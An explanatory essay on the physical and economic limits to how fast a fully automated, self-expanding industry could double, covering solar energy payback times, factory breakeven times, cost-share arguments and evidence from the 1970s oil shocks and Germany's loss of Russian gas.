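# What limits how fast an automated industry can double: energy, or construction time, materials and know-how

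## What does it mean for a limit to bind an automated industry's growth?

A self-expanding industry is a set of mines, power plants, factories and machines that together make more of themselves without human labour. No such industry exists, but the idea has a long history in economics. In a paper that appeared in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. No single machine has to copy itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the organisation Forethought, describes factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that only the whole collection can replicate.

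An extra factory is of little use today without workers to staff it, and the supply of workers grows slowly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) If machines under AI control could do all the work, output could go into new capacity instead, and growth would compound. Its pace would still be limited, whether by energy, construction time, the supply of materials, or the mastery of difficult manufacturing.

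### Measuring growth

An industry's doubling time is how long its productive capacity takes to double. If an industry can make 1,000 tonnes of machinery a year now, and its capacity is 2,000 tonnes a year twelve months later, its doubling time is one year.

The growth rate expresses the doubling time as continuous growth per year. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives the doubling time in years. A growth rate of 0.69 per year is one doubling a year, 0.35 is a doubling every two years, and 2.8 is a doubling every three months. At 0.69 per year, capacity grows by 100% over the year, not 69%, because new capacity starts producing more capacity at once.

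Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a thing, from raw material to finished product. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) gives figures of about 76 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium and 13 for steel. A stretch of power line with 10 kg of aluminium and 20 kg of steel therefore embodies about 1,000 megajoules, plus the energy used to shape the metal.

Energy payback time is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. An industry that runs only on such panels has a shortest possible doubling time, called its energy floor, no matter how much it has of everything else.

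### Three ways to run short

A limit binds when relaxing it would speed growth and relaxing the others would do little. The test is to give the industry more of one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the doubling time falls. How much of that thing the industry uses, or what it pays for it, doesn't determine whether it limits growth.

A limit may bind only in part. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* applies the test to energy, using American production data with robots in place of workers. Making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Growth rises no further because machine tools and steel then limit it.

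A limit can also hold growth back in quite different ways. An automated workshop might be able to build a complete copy of itself in six months when it has everything it needs. If the copies do the same, one workshop becomes 256 in four years. Taking away the things they need, one at a time, shows how the effects differ.

Suppose the workshop's generator supplies only half the electricity its machines could use, and every copy of the workshop comes with the same generator. The machines stand idle half the time, so each doubling takes a year instead of six months. The power shortage is a rate limit, because it slows every doubling, at any size.

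Suppose instead that power is plentiful but there is only enough ore within reach for fifteen more workshops. The industry doubles four times at full speed, then stops growing at sixteen workshops, and more power will not restart it. This is a size limit, which caps how many doublings are possible.

Finally, suppose the workshop has all the power and ore it can use, but needs two years to learn to make one essential precision bearing. It doesn't grow during those two years, then doubles every six months, as it would have done from the start if it could already make the bearing. This is a start-up delay, which postpones the first doubling but doesn't change the pace afterwards.

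| Number of workshops after | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing lacking | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Short of power | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Short of ore | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Short of a skill | 1 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

After four years, all the hampered workshops have reached sixteen, so someone who counted only then could not tell which shortage was limiting each one. Six years later, the workshop that lacked a skill is 64 times as large as the one that lacks power, and the one without ore is still at sixteen.

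The same resource can limit growth in more than one of these ways. Energy limits the rate of growth when power plants take a long time to generate as much energy as it took to build them, but Davidson and Hadshar also treat it as the eventual limit on size. They suppose that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which totals about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, goes to robots that each draw 100 watts, as a human body does. That would power 10¹⁴ robots, so the doublings would have to stop at around that number. Ore can also limit both rate and size, because an industry that has used up its best deposits turns to poorer ones, which need more machinery per tonne, so a shortage that will eventually end growth can slow it first.

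Labour can also limit an industry's size. Binder argues that if machines could do everything except one task in twenty, the people freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one. Production could then grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers.

Several common objections to fast growth concern the start-up delay. The present economy is heavy in services and consumer goods and light in machinery, metals and construction. In the simulations in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, it takes a few years to shift towards the mix that grows fastest. New technology also spreads slowly. Binder replies that slow adoption at worst postpones the growth. That is correct, but the delay matters a good deal for predicting the first five years.

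### Buying power and parts

Whether a limit binds an industry's growth depends largely on whether the industry can buy from others. An embedded industry, one that operates inside the human economy, can buy what it lacks. A robot factory that runs short of electricity can outbid other grid customers, and one that cannot make its own bearings can order them.

An independent industry needs energy closure, which means that it supplies all its own energy, including the energy to build its power supply. It also needs parts closure, which means that it makes every part it uses. The *Solar Breeder* wiki page of Open Source Ecology, a project that designs open-source industrial machines, describes a version of energy closure in which existing solar arrays power the mining, refining, manufacturing and installation needed to add more arrays.

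The difference affects how to interpret past growth rates. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high, but all these industries were embedded. Solar panel makers, for example, bought electricity from grids that others had built, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast panels could multiply using only the electricity they generate.

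An industry that keeps doubling can also only be embedded temporarily. Suppose an automated industry starts by using 1% of the world's electricity. After seven doublings with no gain in efficiency, it needs 128% of what the world generated at the start. Well before then, it has to build power plants as fast as it builds everything else, whether or not it still trades with humans. The automated sector that Binder describes ends up in that position, needing neither human labour nor inputs from the rest of the economy.

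### Published doubling times

Estimates run from about two years down to a few days, and they do not all measure the same thing.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) estimates that a whole industrial economy, fully automated but using existing production methods, would double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how intensively the factories run. The estimate allows for construction delays and poorer mines, and it agrees with several earlier ones that also assume full automation, including one by the economist Robin Hanson from 2001. Binder estimates that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect robots to double in about a year at first, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". That range probably reflects the current state of knowledge.

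The short estimates all depend on better technology. Davidson and Hadshar think that robots could eventually double in days or weeks, largely by analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. On the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* also describes doubling in weeks, but only for a solar power supply and the factories that build it. It leaves open whether robots and computer chips could double as fast.

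The animal analogy is the weakest of these arguments. Davidson and Hadshar first presented doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. In the comments on the forum version of *The industrial explosion*, a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator. A reply, apparently from Davidson or Hadshar, conceded that "upper bound" was wrong. The true limit might be faster, if engineers can beat evolution, or slower, if nothing as simple as a fruit fly could rebuild an economy.

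Nearly all the figures above rest on an assumption noted in the same reply, that the industry reinvests all its output. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20%, doublings would take five times as long. In Binder's middle case, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. The figures are also calculations of what production could physically do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum thought these calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

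### The two positions

One view is that energy would allow doubling in weeks to months, so other limits come first. The most detailed physical argument for this is in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material that is there only so they can survive decades outdoors. A thin plastic-film panel that has to last just one year needs far less, and Binder calculates that a complete system of this kind, with batteries and 1,000 km of transmission, could generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Cost also seems to support this view, because energy makes up only a few percent of manufacturing cost, so a manufacturer could pay several times the usual price for power and still make a profit. People who find this convincing disagree about what the bottleneck is instead. Binder suspects complex machinery such as robots, vehicles and chips, which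 has long supply chains. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle, but Binder doubted it because chips are a small part of the equipment that the economy needs.

The other position holds that energy closure is the one constraint an independent industry cannot remove by buying from outside. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* gave the example of a solar-powered factory that copies itself. Before the daughter factory can run, the parent has to gather the energy needed to make the daughter's panels. The energy payback time, which is how long panels take to generate the energy used to make them, therefore sets a minimum on the doubling time. For present-day energy systems the payback time is around a year, and on this view an industry whose panels took that long could not double every month, even with excellent factories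 and unlimited ore. The low price of energy would not refute this, because it reflects what power costs in an economy that has plenty to sell, and an independent industry has no one to buy from.

Binder agrees that panels could not reproduce faster than their payback time allows, even if everything else were free, and he finds that energy is the most tightly constrained part of the economy with current technology. But he argues that the payback time can fall. A reply to the commenter on *The industrial explosion* made the same objection, arguing that no law of physics requires a year rather than a day or two, and that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double that quickly. The two sides therefore disagree about how far the payback time can fall in practice, and about what else would be the slowest step by then. If the payback time were a year, energy closure would hold an independent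 industry to roughly the pace Binder computes for the whole economy, but at ten days it would matter only if factories, robots and chip plants could also reproduce themselves within weeks.

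## How fast could an industry double if energy were its only limit?

Suppose an independent industry has all the ore it needs, builds factories instantly and can make any part. Only energy would limit its growth. Because it generates all its own power, its fastest possible growth depends on how much energy it takes to build each addition.

The energy payback time of solar panels accounts for only part of the energy an industry needs to double. The industry also has to use energy to build machines that run on the new power, because adding panels alone doesn't increase what it can make.

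### Deriving the energy floor

Let A be the energy payback time of the power system, in years. If A is one year, a system that delivers one kilowatt takes about 8,800 kWh to build, which is the energy it delivers in a year.

Let B be the energy used to build the machines (their embodied energy) divided by the power they draw. This is also a length of time. If B is half a year, a machine that draws one kilowatt took half a kilowatt-year of energy to build, and it uses the same amount in its first six months of running.

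Now suppose the industry generates P kilowatts and grows at a rate g, so that it adds capacity at a rate of gP kilowatts per year. The new power systems take A × gP of its power and the new machines take B × gP. Together they cannot take more than the P kilowatts that the industry generates:

(A + B) × gP ≤ P, and therefore g ≤ 1/(A + B)

P cancels out, so the limit doesn't depend on the industry's size. The embodied energy of the panels and machines already includes the electricity used to make them, so we don't count that electricity again.

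If the energy payback time (A) is one year and the energy needed to make the machines (B) adds half a year, each new kilowatt takes 1.5 kilowatt-years of energy to build. The growth rate then cannot exceed 0.67 per year, so doubling takes at least about 12.5 months. If the machines took no energy to make, the minimum doubling time would be 0.693 times the payback time, or 8.3 months.

In the example of the solar-powered factory that copies itself, doubling takes the panels' full one-year payback time because the parent gathers all the energy for the daughter's panels before any of them start working. If the parent instead connects each panel as soon as it is ready, the early panels supply some of the energy for making the later ones, and doubling could take 8.3 months.

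So far we have assumed that the industry spends all its power on growth, but it would need some to replace worn-out equipment. If A is one year and 4% of the power systems wear out each year, replacing them takes 4% of the industry's power. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, replacing them takes another 5%, because B is half a year. People might also want some of the power for themselves.

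| Claims on the industry's power | Power left for growth | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.67 | 12.5 months |
| Replacement | 91% | 0.61 | 13.7 months |
| Replacement, and people use half | 41% | 0.27 | 30 months |

Replacing worn-out equipment makes little difference here because the equipment lasts much longer than it takes to produce the energy used to build it. Consumption matters more. If people use half the power, the doubling time more than doubles, because the industry still has to replace worn-out equipment with the other half.

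### Payback times of present-day panels

Solar panels now take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regularly updated survey from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany. The time depends on sunlight. The previous year's edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) gave 1.1 years for a European-made system in northern Europe and 0.9 years for one in southern Europe.

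The International Energy Agency's solar research programme gets similar results. In *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024) found that rooftop systems in Europe had a payback time of 1.0 year for panels made of monocrystalline silicon, now the standard material, and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride, a thinner alternative. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, used data from 2021 and gave 1.2 and 0.9 years.

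Much of the energy goes into the silicon. Manufacturers purify it, melt it, grow it into large crystals and saw the crystals into wafers. Based on figures from Stucki and colleagues, these steps and the assembly of cells and panels use roughly 56 kWh of electricity per square metre of panel. In their European case, a square metre generates about 204 kWh a year, so it takes over three months to recover this electricity alone. The rest of the payback time comes from the energy used to heat the silicon plants' processes and to make the glass, frame, mounting, cables and inverter (the device that converts the panels' direct current for the grid).

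Manufacturers have cut the energy needed to build solar capacity mainly by using less silicon and getting more power from it. Philipps and Warmuth report that silicon use fell from about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024. In *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (pv magazine, 2026), Matthias Stucki says that thinner saw wires now waste less silicon and that manufacturers recycle more of their offcuts.

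The payback time may have fallen further since the 2024 assessment, but it is hard to say by how much. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026), the most recent inventory of what goes into a panel, draws on assessments of 83 factories. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026), which presents the new data, reported emissions of 19.7 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh for a silicon rooftop system, compared with 35.8 in the 2024 assessment.

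The drop in emissions doesn't show that the payback time has nearly halved too, because a factory that switches to cleaner electricity emits less even if it uses just as much. The silicon data also come from bids for French solar contracts, which favour low-carbon suppliers, and Götz and colleagues warn that this may bias the data. For the cell-making step, the new inventory lists 16.6 to 19.9 kWh of electricity per square metre, up from 9.7 in the old one. A panel takes 12 to 18 days to generate the difference.

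These payback times do not include batteries, which an industry running on its own solar power would need if it worked at night. Götz and colleagues reused older data for lithium-ion storage, so there is no equally recent figure for it, but Binder's figures allow a rough estimate. He estimates that making an iron-air battery takes 3.8 times the energy it can store, and that lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material for the same storage. If they also take ten times as much energy to make, building enough lithium-ion storage for twelve hours of solar output would use about 19 days of that output. This would add only about 5% to a payback time of one year.

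### Counting fuel or counting electricity

The method of counting energy makes a bigger difference than batteries do. Most published payback times use primary energy, the energy in the original fuel. A power station turns only part of that energy into electricity, so these calculations credit a solar panel with all the fuel a power station would have burned to match its output. Philipps and Warmuth assume power stations convert 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

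Suppose making a solar panel takes 150 kWh of fuel burned directly for heat, plus electricity that takes another 150 kWh of fuel to generate. The total is 300 kWh of fuel. If the panel delivers 105 kWh of electricity a year, which a power station would burn 300 kWh of fuel to generate, its energy payback time is one year.

An industry that runs only on solar electricity has no fuel to burn. If its electric furnaces use as much energy as the burners they replace, the heat takes 150 kWh of electricity. The other 150 kWh of fuel had generated only 52.5 kWh of electricity, so the industry needs to supply only that amount in its place. Making the panel therefore takes 202.5 kWh of electricity, and the payback time is 1.9 years.

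Another method divides the full 300 kWh of fuel by the 105 kWh of electricity delivered each year, which gives 2.9 years. This is too long for an all-solar industry, because it includes heat wasted in power stations that the industry doesn't have.

The right figure for energy closure thus depends on how much of the energy used to make panels is heat and how much is electricity. On this basis, Binder's estimate of 1.6 years for an electrified economy, which he derives from national accounts, is plausible. It implies that today's solar power could not double on its own output in less than about 13 months, even if the machines using the power took no energy to build. The one-year figures would give about eight months. Either way, an industry powered only by present-day panels could not double in weeks.

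Continuing the past trend would not change this. According to Philipps and Warmuth, the payback time has fallen by 12.8% with each doubling of the total capacity of panels ever made. At that rate, getting from one year to ten days would take about 26 more doublings. That total would then be hundreds of times greater than the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a payback time of days would require a different kind of panel.

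### A solar system that lasts one year

Binder's design is based on the fact that most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to protect it. A standard silicon panel weighs 11.6 kg per square metre, according to Philipps and Warmuth, and two-thirds of that is glass and less than 3% is silicon. Binder's panel weighs about 0.1 kg per square metre. At his figure of 76 megajoules per kilogram for producing aluminium, the frame alone of a standard panel takes about 112 megajoules per square metre of panel to make, while his entire panel takes 4.1.

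The panel is a sheet of plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer need only be half a micrometre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Plastic sheets account for about half the panel's embodied energy, and thin coatings that keep out moisture account for most of the rest.

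At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over the day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts per square metre, or 3.5 megajoules a day. At that rate, the film generates as much energy as it took to make in a little over a day.

Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Charging one turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging it lets the iron rust. The ore takes almost no energy to supply, but some of the energy used in the first charge is never recovered, because turning rust back into iron takes less energy than turning the original ore into iron. This unrecovered energy is the largest single part of the energy needed to build the battery. The battery returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, so the solar field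 needs about a third more film than it would without storage.

The last component is a 1,000 km power line with aluminium conductors on steel towers. It takes about as much energy to build as everything else combined. The table gives the energy needed to build each part, in days of the system's output. "Today's processes" means the energy that industry now uses to make the materials.

| Part of the system | Today's processes | Thermodynamic floor |
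| --- | --- | --- |
| Film panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The thermodynamic floor is the least energy that the laws of physics allow for turning raw materials into finished ones. Industry will probably not get close to it for every material. The best iron and aluminium plants use roughly twice the minimum, and that ratio has hardly changed in decades. For copper, the chemistry needs no net energy, but mines use energy to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. The 10.4-day figure is therefore the more useful one.

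The payback time rises from 4.3 days with the factories next to the panels to 28 days with a 3,000 km power line. At 1,000 km, leaving out the batteries raises it to 12.3 days, because the line then has to carry the whole day's output in a surge around noon, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor.

Replacing panels every year would take about the same share of their energy output as replacing conventional panels every 30 years. If the system stopped growing, replacing all of it every year would take about 3% of its output. A conventional panel that lasts 30 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it also needs about 3%.

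### Charging for the factories

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the power system could double in about seven days. But that payback time counts only the energy that goes into the system's materials, manufacture and installation. Smelters, wire mills and chip plants also take energy to build, and a fast-growing industry has to build a lot of them.

For example, Binder's aluminium smelting cell embodies 2.6 terajoules. In a year, it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium that embody about 62 terajoules, so the energy passing through the cell matches the energy used to build it after 16 days. Binder calls this the breakeven time, which is B in the formula above.

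If the cell ran for a year before the industry needed another one, building it would add only about 4% to the energy needed to make each tonne of aluminium. An industry that doubles every 13 days has to build more cells while most of its existing ones are new and have made little aluminium. The average age of equipment in a steadily growing industry is one divided by the growth rate, or about 19 days at that pace, so building the cells adds more than 80% to the energy needed per tonne.

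The energy cost of a new power system thus rises with the growth rate. Binder estimates the direct energy and the breakeven time for 36 processes, from smelting to installation. For each one he multiplies the two together, then adds up the results to get 154, in units of days squared. With g as the growth rate per day, the payback time including factories is

10.4 + 154g days

Growth at the limit uses all the power, so g times this payback time must equal one:

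154g² + 10.4g = 1

The squared term appears because faster growth requires more power systems and increases the energy needed to build each one. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, which corresponds to a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

Some processes require far more energy than they use directly, because their plants also take energy to build. Making the silicon switches for the power converters takes 0.12 days of the system's output, but the plants that make them have a breakeven time of 151 days. At this growth rate, building those plants takes about eight times as much energy as running them.

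The equation counts the factories that make the power system, but not the factories that make those factories. The formula 1/(A + B) includes every layer of factories. The average breakeven time in Binder's list is about 15 days. If the uncounted machinery has the same average, A is 10.4 days, B is 15 days and the doubling time is just under 18 days.

Binder also repeats the calculation with factories as heavy and expensive as today's, including the equipment in their supply chains, and gets a doubling time of 32 days. This is probably the best figure for someone who accepts his solar design but doubts that engineers could also make factories lighter and cheaper. It still leaves out construction delays, though these add only a few days to the 13-day version.

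### How well the design holds up

Nobody has built this system. According to Forethought, Binder has a PhD in physics and works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He designed it with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic AI model, and used a later version, Opus 4.8, to estimate the size of the factories. An error in either set of estimates could easily go unnoticed until someone tried to make the parts.

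Binder checks the factory estimates against American production statistics. For most of the ten processes that matter most, today's plants have breakeven times between one and six times as long as his, and two of his plants are heavier than their modern equivalents. Trucks are the exception, with a breakeven time today 19 times as long as his, mainly because today's trucks spend much of their time parked while his run around the clock. These optimistic assumptions change the result by a factor of about two and a half, as the 32-day result shows.

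We have less evidence to check the panels against. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, so 25% for a finished panel is ambitious but not absurd. It is still unclear whether such a thin film could survive outdoors for a year. There are no factory data either, because no one makes such film at scale. Even for the more familiar panels that put perovskite on top of silicon, Götz and colleagues had to reuse data from an earlier edition.

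However, the film accounts for less than two days of the 10.4-day payback time, so even a large error in Binder's estimate of the energy needed to make it wouldn't change the conclusion much. If the film took ten times as much energy as he estimates, the payback time would rise to about 26 days, and the doubling time would be three to four weeks, depending on how many extra factories the film required.

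The batteries depend on a catalyst that speeds up the reaction with oxygen. Researchers have shown it working for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. Binder regards that lifetime as the biggest open assumption in the battery. It matters less than it seems because simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%, and because the average battery would be only about 450 hours old in an industry that doubled every 13 days. Batteries that failed after a month would be a serious nuisance in a slow-growing industry, but that industry would have power to spare for replacing them.

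A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only the power supply and the plants that build it. It includes the energy embodied in the trucks and robots that deliver and install the equipment, but not the factories that make those trucks and robots. It also assumes that robot labour is always available. Supplies of some scarce elements, such as caesium for the perovskite, are a separate problem.

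Even with a very short energy payback time, the industry's other machines could keep it from doubling within weeks. If the payback time fell from one year to Binder's 10.4 days, but the machines that use the power still had a B of half a year, the industry's doubling time would fall from 12.5 months to 4.4 months. The power system would then account for only about 5% of the energy needed for growth, so even solar panels that took no energy to make would barely speed it up further. Half a year lies between the breakeven times Binder finds from the same American statistics for aluminium production (38 days) and semiconductors (235 days).

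Binder's result is therefore good evidence against the claim that solar power could never reproduce itself in much less than a year. His 32-day figure would have to be too low by more than a factor of ten for that claim to hold. But for a whole industry to double in weeks, its robots, vehicles and chip plants would also have to take far less energy to build relative to the power they use, and Binder has not designed versions that do.

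## Does energy's small share of manufacturing cost show that it cannot bind?

Most manufacturers spend little on energy. In the US Census Bureau's surveys, purchased fuel and electricity equal between 1% and 2% of the value of American factories' shipments. For machinery makers, the figure is below 1%. Steel mills spend several times the average share, and at aluminium smelters electricity alone is often around a third of production costs.

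These figures are the basis of a simple argument that energy cannot hold back growth. If energy makes up 2% of a factory's costs and its price triples, the factory's costs rise by 4%. A factory with a good profit margin will pay that rather than leave its machines idle. The higher price also rewards anyone who builds more power plants. An economy that devotes 2% of its resources to energy could double that by diverting only another 2%, so it could end a shortage with little sacrifice as long as it can turn other resources into power plants.

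History gives some reason to think energy would not bind. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that scarce resources have never capped economic growth, because people used them more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. But those economies grew by a few percent a year and had decades to adapt, while an industry that doubles every year would have to make the same adjustments much faster.

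### Energy in purchased materials

The Census figures leave out a lot of energy. A machine builder that buys steel also pays for the steelmaker's energy, but its accounts record this as a cost of materials.

Suppose a machine contains a tonne of steel and sells for $15,000, and the builder spends 1% of that, or $150, on its own fuel and electricity. At 13 megajoules per kilogram, making the steel takes about 3,600 kWh. If the steelmaker pays 4 cents per kWh, that adds about $145, so the total energy cost is nearly twice the builder's own energy bill. If the metal were aluminium, at 76 megajoules per kilogram, the energy to make it would cost about $845, and the total energy cost would be between 6% and 7% of the machine's price.

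Adding up the percentages for every firm in a supply chain would overstate the total, because each firm's sales include the materials it bought. Spending across whole economies is a better check. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of how Germany coped without Russian gas, puts normal world spending at about 2% of GDP for oil and 1% for natural gas. Counting the energy in materials therefore raises energy's share, but it remains small for most products.

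### What a cost share can predict

The economic case for using cost shares in this way rests on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity changes GDP by the size of that change multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology accounts for a fifth of all spending, so a 10% fall in its productivity reduces total output by 2%.

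Firms keep buying an input until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so a firm that loses its last dollar's worth of electricity loses about a dollar's worth of output. For example, a factory that loses 1% of its electricity can turn down the heating in its warehouse.

If a factory loses half its electricity, it has to shut down furnaces. The price of electricity reflects only the value of the last unit used, not how much the furnaces depend on it, so the theorem is a poor guide to large shortages. It also describes the economy after it has fully adjusted, which leaves out the output lost during the months or years of adjustment.

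*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the theorem to large changes. The effect of a large change depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs and firms respond by using about 0.5% less of it relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 0.05.

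Moll and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model of an economy that uses gas and everything else. Let s be gas's share of costs before the shortage, g the fraction of the gas that remains, and σ the elasticity. Compared with its starting level, output is

(s × g⁻ᵏ + 1 − s)^(−1/k), where k = 1/σ − 1

If s is 1% and the elasticity is 0.05, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 2.7%. If substitution is impossible, output falls by 20%, because a fifth of the other inputs cannot be used without gas. Even a little flexibility therefore makes the loss much smaller. But the same formula gives much larger losses for deeper shortages.

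| Share of energy lost | Output lost if no substitution | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |

The last column is close to what Hulten's theorem predicts at every level of shortage. At an elasticity of 0.05, the theorem understates the lost output by a factor of about three for a 10% energy shortage and about fifty for a 50% shortage.

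The initial cost share also matters less as the shortage deepens, so a small share protects an economy well against a mild shortage but hardly at all against a severe one. If energy started at 5% of costs instead of 1%, losing half of it at an elasticity of substitution of 0.05 would reduce output by 41% instead of 36%.

### The oil shocks of the 1970s

One way to tell whether an input is hard to replace is to see how spending on it changes when supply falls. If buyers can't easily switch to something else, they bid up the price and spend far more than before, whereas if they can, their spending stays about the same.

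Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world spending on oil rose from about 2% of GDP to 8% in the 1970s, while Moll and colleagues estimate a rise from 1.5% to 7%. The percentage of GDP lost in a supply shock is roughly the percentage of supply lost times the average of the input's share of GDP before and after the shock. Hulten's theorem uses only the share before. If the share rises from 2% to 8%, the average is 5%, so the loss is two and a half times what the theorem implies.

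The full calculation gives a similar answer. In the 2017 draft of Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, allowing for these effects raises the estimated cost of the oil shock from 0.7% to 2.4% of world GDP. The ratio between the two figures is more reliable than either figure, because both depend on the assumed size of the oil loss.

An automated industry would avoid some of the damage. Moll and colleagues cite the economist James Hamilton, who found that a drop in car purchases after oil shocks accounted for a large part of the fall in American GDP. An industry that reinvests all its output doesn't depend on consumers' willingness to spend, so the relevant part of the loss is the output that machines could not produce for lack of energy.

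The oil shocks therefore show that the damage from losing an input can be several times larger than its cost share suggests. But a loss of 2.4% is still modest, so the shocks aren't evidence that losing a small input brings an economy to a halt.

### Germany without Russian gas

A more recent test began in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Until then, Germany had bought about 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and gas supplied a little over a quarter of Germany's energy. The head of the chemical company BASF asked publicly whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy by giving up Russian gas.

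In March 2022, Moll and several coauthors predicted that a sudden end to Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by between 1% and 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at between 6% and 12%. Much of the disagreement was about shortages spreading from one industry to another. If glassmakers had no gas, for example, there would be no bottles, and then no bottled medicine.

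Russia cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra gas from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20%, which was more than the remaining shortfall, and the surplus went into storage. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less.

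German GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. These figures do not directly measure the cost of losing the gas, because nobody knows how fast Germany would otherwise have grown. But a 12% loss would mean that GDP would otherwise have grown by around 12%, which is absurd. Moll and colleagues were judging their own forecast, but their discussant, the economist Tarek Hassan, reached the same verdict. He says in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) that the shock may have been major for BASF but was not for the economy as a whole.

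Output did fall by close to 20% in the industries that use the most energy, such as chemicals, metals and paper. Production in other industries declined only slightly, so the chain reactions didn't happen. Companies replaced some gas with other fuels. One glassmaker switched its melting furnaces to fuel oil. Others bought energy-intensive products instead of making them. BASF cut its German production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, and got ammonia from its plants abroad and from other producers.

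Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% while gas consumption fell by 20%. In the simple model above, this roughly implies an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of about 0.5% of output. If the elasticity stayed the same in a deeper shortage, losing half the gas would reduce output by about 8%.

Engineers often see less flexibility than this because they look at one process at a time. A furnace may have no alternative fuel, but its owner can buy the product elsewhere, or customers can use something different. Substitution also gets easier with time, because a furnace can be converted over a summer even if it can't be converted overnight.

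The German case is good evidence that a moderate energy shortage would do limited damage to an automated industry inside the human economy. It is much weaker evidence about an independent industry, which could not import gas, oil, electricity and ammonia as Germany could. Germany's output also fell most in products, including metals and chemicals, that a self-expanding industry would need in large amounts.

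The gas shortage also removed only about 5% of Germany's energy, since gas supplied about 27% of the total and its use fell by 20%. An industry that runs entirely on its own solar power has no other fuel to switch to.

Good policy also helped, as Hassan points out. The forecasts assumed that people would still have a reason to save gas, and Germany preserved that reason by paying households and firms based on their past consumption instead of capping the price. Someone who used less gas kept the payment and saved the full market price of each unit they didn't use. A price cap would have given people less reason to cut back.

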